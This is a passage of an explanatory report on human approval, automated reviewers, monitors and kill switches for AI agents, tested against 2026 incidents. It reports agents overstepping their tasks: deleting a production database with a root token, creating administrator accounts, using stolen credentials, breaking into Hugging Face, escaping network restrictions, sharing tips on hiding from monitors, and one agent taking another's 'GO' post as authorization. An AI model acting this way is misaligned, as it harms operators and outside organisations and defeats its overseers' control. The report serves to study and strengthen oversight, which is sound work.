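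Listing the actions that need approval works best when the harm can happen only through one tool. Every payment from the accounts agent has to go through the bank, so the company can hold payments for approval whatever steps led to them. Listing is harder for a coding agent that can run any command, because there are too many ways to delete a file for anyone to list.

### Judging a request

Reviewers often see too little to judge a request. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

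*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested different approval screens and found that most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the relevant evidence. Reviewers approved even fewer unsafe actions, and decided faster, when the screen also showed the action's consequence, though the size of this additional effect is very uncertain. For the payment to the account ending 77, the screen could show that the company has never paid this account, that its supplier record lists an account ending 31, and that the new number came from an email attachment.

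A confident but wrong summary could mislead the reviewer, so each statement should link to its evidence. The study didn't test whether reviewers would catch errors in the summary. Participants who saw the consequence also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from greater caution rather than better judgement.

People seem to find plans easier to judge than single commands. Anthropic says Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably unhelpful rather than dangerous, but the rejection rate shows that users read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 systems and found that most request approval for single tool calls rather than plans.

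Approving a plan can't replace approving the exact arguments, though. A clerk could reasonably approve "Pay every invoice that matches its order" without seeing the account numbers. A company could ask the clerk to approve the plan once and then ask again only about payments to new accounts.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's figure in August 2026 was 97 per cent.

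A careful reviewer can have a high acceptance rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9 per cent. To find out whether people were reading approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

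Claude Code's automated alternative, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). The testers refused only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic sells the product, and its testers may have been less careful than a clerk with access to the company's bank account, because they had no files or money of their own at risk. The randomized study of permission policies suggests that people can do better, but participants who approved actions step by step still accepted 40 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw, which is far too many for approval to be a company's only protection.

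The number of approval requests probably matters as much as who reviews them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a reviewer about 5 actions a day with one that asks about 500, and argues that the first can be safer because each harmless request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Its results come from a model rather than human reviewers, but the drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study fits the argument.

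Many users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In the study of file damage, approval was automatic in 80 of the 105 incidents involving user review.

### An automated reviewer and its errors

Auto mode allows some calls by rule, such as those that read files or edit them inside the project. A second language model, the classifier, checks the rest before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls, as suggested earlier for AlignmentCheck. Leaving out the agent's explanations also prevents them from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision.

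The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision about a call, then reasons at length only if it flagged the call. In Anthropic's tests, this second step cut false positives from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of overeager actions the classifier missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The table gives results for the whole system.

| Test | Number of cases | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
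| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | 0.4% | Not measured |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | Not measured | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Not measured | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | Not measured | 11% |

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to overstepping, but it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

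Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81 per cent of dangerous actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios. Some of the missed actions bypassed the classifier because auto mode allows edits to project files without a check. Ambiguous cases are harder than ordinary work, so 81 per cent isn't an estimate of the usual miss rate, but they are the cases a company would most want a reviewer to catch.

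Anthropic also commissioned a test in which three of its models each faced 720 hijacking attempts through planted text. None succeeded with auto mode on. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against its latest models, so the result is mainly evidence of the models' own resistance to hijacking.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue, as in agentic steering. Ending the session at the first block would make long tasks impractical, because wrongly blocking even 0.4 per cent of calls would end more than half of harmless 200-call sessions. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode prompts a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process but leaves the agent's credentials valid.

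A company could also use such a classifier to decide which calls a person reviews. Suppose its agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and the classifier has the error rates measured on real calls and real overstepping. It would flag about 40 harmless calls and 8 dangerous ones. At two minutes per call, a person could review all 48 flagged calls in about an hour and a half, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. One in six flagged calls would be dangerous, which gives the reviewer a reason to read them. About two dangerous calls would still get through each day.

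The delay is less of a problem with 48 requests a day, but if each answer takes ten minutes, the agents still wait a total of eight hours. An agent may be able to do other work in the meantime. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business depends on.

### Two OpenAI designs for flagged agents

OpenAI has used two defaults for agents that a monitor flags. It described the first on 20 July 2026, after it had paused internal access to the long-running model that split the token. A new monitor checks the model's whole trace for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and may let it continue if the alarm was false.

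OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it ran. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its original behaviour.

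OpenAI also doesn't report how well users responded to the alerts. A user knows what the task was supposed to involve, which helps them notice when an agent is confused or oversteps. But the user also wants the task finished and may not recognize a security problem.

The second design is the 30-minute rule mentioned earlier, which OpenAI announced on 18 August for training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the rule applies to the highest-priority alerts, which go to the safety, security and research teams when the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

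If the teams are still unsure at the deadline, they are expected to pause the activity, which is a good rule for doubtful cases. But the activity continues while they investigate. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring first detecting a problem, so an agent could keep running for up to an hour between detection and the deadline. At four calls a second, it could make 14,400 calls in that time.

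Letting the activity continue during the investigation may make sense for a large training run in an isolated environment, where a pause leaves expensive computers idle. It makes much less sense for the accounts agent, which has a working bank token and would lose only a few minutes if paused first. The July design is better for such an agent, preferably with someone other than the user deciding about security alarms.

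### Restoring access

AWS recommends a written procedure for responders to quarantine or restore an agent manually. It also recommends requiring more than one person to approve a restoration, so that the agent isn't reactivated too early. One person should still be able to stop an agent, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

AWS doesn't specify how many people should approve or what each should check. For the accounts agent, a security responder could confirm what caused the alarm and remove any planted text, while the head of accounts checks which payments went through and which permissions the agent still needs. If each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of missing a remaining problem, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 20 per cent of the time when the second just trusts the first.

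Requiring a second approver can also keep a wrongly stopped agent offline longer. One person on call might restore it within minutes, but a second might not be available until morning. A company could let one person restore a single session and require two to restore the agent's identity or its bank token.

The agent should come back with a new credential, in case someone has copied the old one, and with fewer permissions at first. For a day, the accounts agent could prepare payments for the clerk to send. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises increasing an agent's autonomy in stages.

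### The Five Eyes guidance and Article 14

Cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It says agents should have human approval before they take high-impact actions, and that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. It also recommends that agents stop and ask a person by default in uncertain situations.

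The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that need human review include system resets, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. Read literally, the last example could include every web search and produce far too many approval requests, so an operator should limit it to sensitive data or new destinations. The agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs, which would protect the evidence investigators need after an agent is hijacked.

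One proposal for high-stakes actions is to have several agents agree on the action before a person approves it. This could catch one agent's mistake, but the extra agents would add little protection against a hijack if they all read the same planted text.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what the system is for. An agent that screens job applicants is likely to qualify, while one that pays invoices probably doesn't. *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

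Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, but for some biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The requirement for a safe state is demanding because revocation alone can leave work half finished, as with the invoice that was paid but still marked as open.

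The article also requires providers to help the people overseeing a system remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone is unlikely to help a reviewer who has already answered 50 prompts, so the number of requests needs a limit too. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven division of responsibility for the problem between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them.

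These duties don't apply yet because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives their new start date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on machinery.

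## Recent incidents tested against automatic triggers

An automatic stop needs a signal to trigger it, and it has to take effect before the agent does damage. Four cases from 2026 can be tested against both conditions by asking the same questions about each. Did the agents make a burst of calls or get stuck in a loop? Would another signal have raised an alarm? Would credential revocation have come in time? Would an approval step have caught the action?

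The published accounts mostly document what the agents did and when people noticed. Claims about what a different control would have achieved are usually inferences, and the table marks each claim as documented or inferred.

| Case | Burst or loop | Another signal | Revocation in time | Approval step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS deletion, 24 April | No, one call (documented) | Yes, a test task that deletes live data (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes, if the cloud provider had required it (inferred) |
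| OpenAI outage, 4 July | Yes, sustained high volume (documented) | Yes, an alert on 27 June (documented) | Only if it covered accounts the agents had created (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 11–13 July | Yes for the group, unclear for each agent (inferred) | Yes, according to OpenAI's later tests (inferred) | For some credentials (inferred) | For many actions, according to OpenAI's later tests (inferred) |
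| OpenAI training run, 20 September | No, a few trial queries and 18 more (documented) | Yes, an alert after about 15 minutes (documented) | Probably no credential to revoke (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) |

### One call at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent deleted the company's live production database and all the backups stored on the same volume. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them in nine seconds with a single API call to the cloud provider Railway.

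Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent misused a root API token during a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes. A routine test task shouldn't need a token that can delete live data, so the agent seems to have gone beyond its task. There is no mention of planted instructions in these accounts.

A single call could not have triggered any of the repetition rules. Other signals were probably available, such as the agent's first use of that token or a deletion of live data during a test task. But an alarm would have prevented the deletion only if software had held the call while checking it. If revocation had taken 35 seconds, the maximum delay for OpenAI's Control Room, it would have come 26 seconds after the deletion ended. Revoking the token afterwards would still have made sense, because the agent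 could have used it to delete something else.

Railway might have saved the database by holding the deletion request until someone at PocketOS confirmed it through a channel the agent couldn't use. A prompt inside Cursor would have been weaker protection because people who see many approval prompts tend to accept them without checking. Separate backups would have limited the loss even if someone had approved the deletion by mistake. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS lost months of data and was offline for 30 hours.

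When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had violated. The list shows that a model can repeat a rule it has just broken, but it's poor evidence of why the agent made the call, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. In his own account, Crane blames two vendors, but his company was also partly responsible because a root token was within the agent's reach.

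### The outage on 4 July

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an outage caused by the volume of agents' calls, with no attacker involved. OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to agents in isolated training and test environments. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for each other there. Late on 4 July, sustained high-volume activity by agents made the service unavailable, and OpenAI had to rebuild it.

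OpenAI doesn't say how many calls there were or how many were identical, so the outage may have come from loops, from thousands of different requests or from both. A token bucket at the service would probably have slowed the traffic before it caused an outage. A bucket for each credential would have been too coarse, because many of the agents shared a credential by design, and the busiest would have used up the others' allowance. Human approval wouldn't have helped much either, since nobody would want to approve each request for a software package.

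OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks which network connections other machines accept. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software, and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

That was a mistake in hindsight, but the alert was harder to judge than it looks, because an agent in a hacking test may well probe a network as part of its task. A port sweep by the accounts agent would be a strong sign of trouble. A rule that ended any run after a port sweep would have stopped this one a week before the outage, but it would probably have stopped a number of legitimate tests too.

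Revoking the shared credential on 27 June wouldn't have been enough, because agents had created two administrator accounts the evening before. A responder therefore has to look for accounts an agent has created as well as the credentials somebody gave it. OpenAI found an unauthorized account on 5 July, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They also built a new message board that didn't require a credential, so revoking credentials had no effect on it.

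### Hugging Face and the credentials of strangers

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems because they expected to find answers to their tests there. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He said it mapped out what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously, which would make it harder to detect with a rule triggered by damage.

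About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. That is an average of 58 per agent. If the agents posted these over about five days, the board received nearly 600 an hour, but each agent contributed only about one every two hours. A rule that counts each agent's posts could have missed the activity entirely, while a counter on the shared service would have had a much better chance. (The agents made many other tool calls, which these figures leave out.)

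A progress test might not have fired either. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents were stuck on their assigned tasks but kept gaining new credentials and access. A test that counts any new result as progress would have let them continue, so the test would have to measure progress on the assigned task.

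OpenAI couldn't revoke some of the credentials, but it could have stopped its agents from using them. On 10 July at 09:41 UTC, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server followed at 04:38 the next day. Revoking the tokens in those 19 hours could have blocked this route, but Hugging Face would first have had to find out that they were exposed.

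Hugging Face revoked the exposed credentials, replaced a wider set as a precaution and changed its alerting so that serious signals reach responders immediately, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*. The revocation also helped to identify the source. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which is how OpenAI realized the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

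### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert that led OpenAI to the agents concerned its own systems. The times below are in UTC and come from its technical report.

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual identity-related API calls | – |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
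| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

A rule that revoked the right credentials at 12:03 could have protected the 956 secrets, even if the tokens had kept working for another hour. The delay also put detection at risk, because the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

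Cancelling tokens one by one wouldn't have been enough. Agents in one run had recovered a signing key that let them create administrator tokens Artifactory accepted. Until OpenAI replaced the key, they could make another token after each revocation. So ending the runs was more important, and OpenAI then had to replace the key before anyone restarted them.

Shutting down the models took much longer. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the model family mainly responsible. It then found another version with little traffic and shut that down on 29 July. A model-wide kill switch has the same weakness as credential revocation here, because it depends on a complete list of what is running.

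OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors use a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but they weren't running on these tests. If the breach began with the first leak on 11 July, the page would have come at least five hours before the agents found the 14 tokens. A pause under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts could then have prevented the whole intrusion.

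There are two reasons to be cautious about the claim of earlier detection. First, OpenAI improved the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, which makes the same behaviour easier to detect again. Second, people had received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that investigated the agents' behaviour with METR, says the joint inquiry didn't cover OpenAI's investigation process or its planned fixes. The response times and the claim about earlier detection therefore come from OpenAI alone.

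OpenAI also tested an automated reviewer, which checks tool calls that need extra permissions, on a set of runs from the incident. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. For 1,200 agents, such a reviewer is more realistic than human approval, but it has to get its permissions from a source the agents can't write to. One agent noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorization, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued.

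### The training run on 20 September

OpenAI strengthened its controls after July, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades were not enough. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to identify a blog post's writer without live internet access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's report, the agent's searches failed and a proxy blocked its first attempt to contact a public chatbot. The agent then found a gap in the network restrictions. After a few trial questions, it sent the chatbot 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to get wider access.

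The failed searches, the blocked request and the contact with an outside service, in an environment that wasn't supposed to have any, were better warning signs than the eighteen questions, which were hardly a burst. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert after about 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically. Someone ended it by hand about two and three-quarter hours after the agent's first outside contact.

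TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls the incident a failed kill switch, and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) describes a failed automatic shutdown. OpenAI's account is less clear, because it mentions confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. The software may have failed to carry out a stop, or the alert may never have been connected to one, and each fault would need a different repair. Regular tests with a harmless staged violation would detect either fault, provided they check that the run has actually stopped.

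Even a working switch might not have prevented the questions, because the alert took 15 minutes. The agent had set its program to wait up to 19 seconds for each answer, so 18 questions sent one after another would have taken less than six minutes. The reports don't give the time of each question, but if the agent sent them this way, a faster stop without faster detection might have changed little.

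Revocation probably wouldn't have helped either, since the reports mention no credential for the chatbot. An approval step at the proxy would have missed the questions for the same reason the proxy did. OpenAI fixed this by blocking this kind of access at two independent layers, either of which would have been enough. Its training process had already penalized the behaviour, but a penalty affects what the model learns and doesn't interrupt the run.

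The monitor had also missed or underrated some similar cases. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services in this way, and that the monitor hadn't always given these cases the expected severity. In some cases, an agent's requests had already left the environment, but the alert was misread as a failed attempt to get out because the agent hadn't obtained the information it was seeking. A detector for forbidden connections should therefore respond to the connection, whether or not the agent gets a useful answer.

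### Weeks and months before discovery

In some incidents, nobody raised an alarm until long after the agent had finished. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian health services portal and opened some private files. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 30 days. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data.

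The speed of revocation hardly matters in an incident like this. If a revoked token stopped working after 35 seconds instead of an hour, the 54 days would shrink by less than 0.1 per cent. The false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, according to the Mitiga executive's article. Revoking the model's access at that point couldn't have withdrawn the tip.

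The 30 days before notification are a separate problem, because the laboratory can't cancel another organization's password itself, so a delay in notification in effect delays revocation. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of outside organizations about its agents' actions, and that some agents used exposed passwords to get into online services. An organization that doesn't know its password was used this way has no particular reason to change it, so anyone else who finds it can use it too.

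Sometimes people notice a problem early, but the information doesn't reach anyone who can stop the agents. An internal team at OpenAI observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July, about 40 days later, still didn't know how significant the board was.

Outsiders can also be the first to notice. In September, Fortune reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from monitors. Roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators were already deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. The moderators could remove text and accounts on their own site, but only the agents' operator could end the runs. A laboratory should therefore give outsiders a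 simple way to report its agents and send those reports to the team that operates the kill switch.

The response can be much faster when someone is watching. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of an OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that the activity was under control within about an hour of detection, which is much slower than a 35-second stop but a small fraction of 54 days.

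### Why the cases can't give a rate

These incidents can't show how often automatic revocation works. Measuring a detector's error rates requires counts of both harmful and harmless sessions, but news reports mostly cover harmful ones that a detector missed or caught too late.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a year, of which 50 are harmful. Its automatic rule stops 40 of these and 2,000 harmless ones, and three of the ten it misses become news. A second company has only three harmful sessions, its rule stops none of them, and all three become news. The press reports three failures and no successes at each company, although the first rule has a recall of 80 per cent and the second has a recall of zero. The press also doesn't report the first company's 2,000 false alarms, which reduce its rule's precision to 2 per cent.

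Companies have little reason to publish the missing numbers. Stopping harmless work usually delays somebody by an hour or an afternoon, and a prevented attack has no victim to report it. Describing how a rule caught an attack could also help the next attacker avoid it. A vendor may publicize the attacks its product has stopped, but it has less reason to mention the harmless work it interrupted.

The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company looks for them. Three of the four main cases here involve OpenAI, which has published unusually detailed accounts and is spending months reviewing its agents' past activity. It expects to notify more organizations as it finds more cases. A company that never did such a review would have fewer incidents to disclose, even if its agents behaved worse.

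Hindsight makes the other signals look better than they were. The port sweep on 27 June is an obvious warning in light of what happened in July, but OpenAI would have to count the port sweeps in harmless test runs too to find out whether they would make a good trigger. OpenAI also claims that its new monitor would have detected the intrusion early, but doesn't say how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged in the same week.

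A company can get better figures from its own agents by recording the outcome of every alarm and having people read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. If they read 3,000 of these sessions and find no harm, and would have recognized it, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged sessions is harmful. With 100,000 unflagged sessions a year, that could still mean nearly 100 missed incidents.
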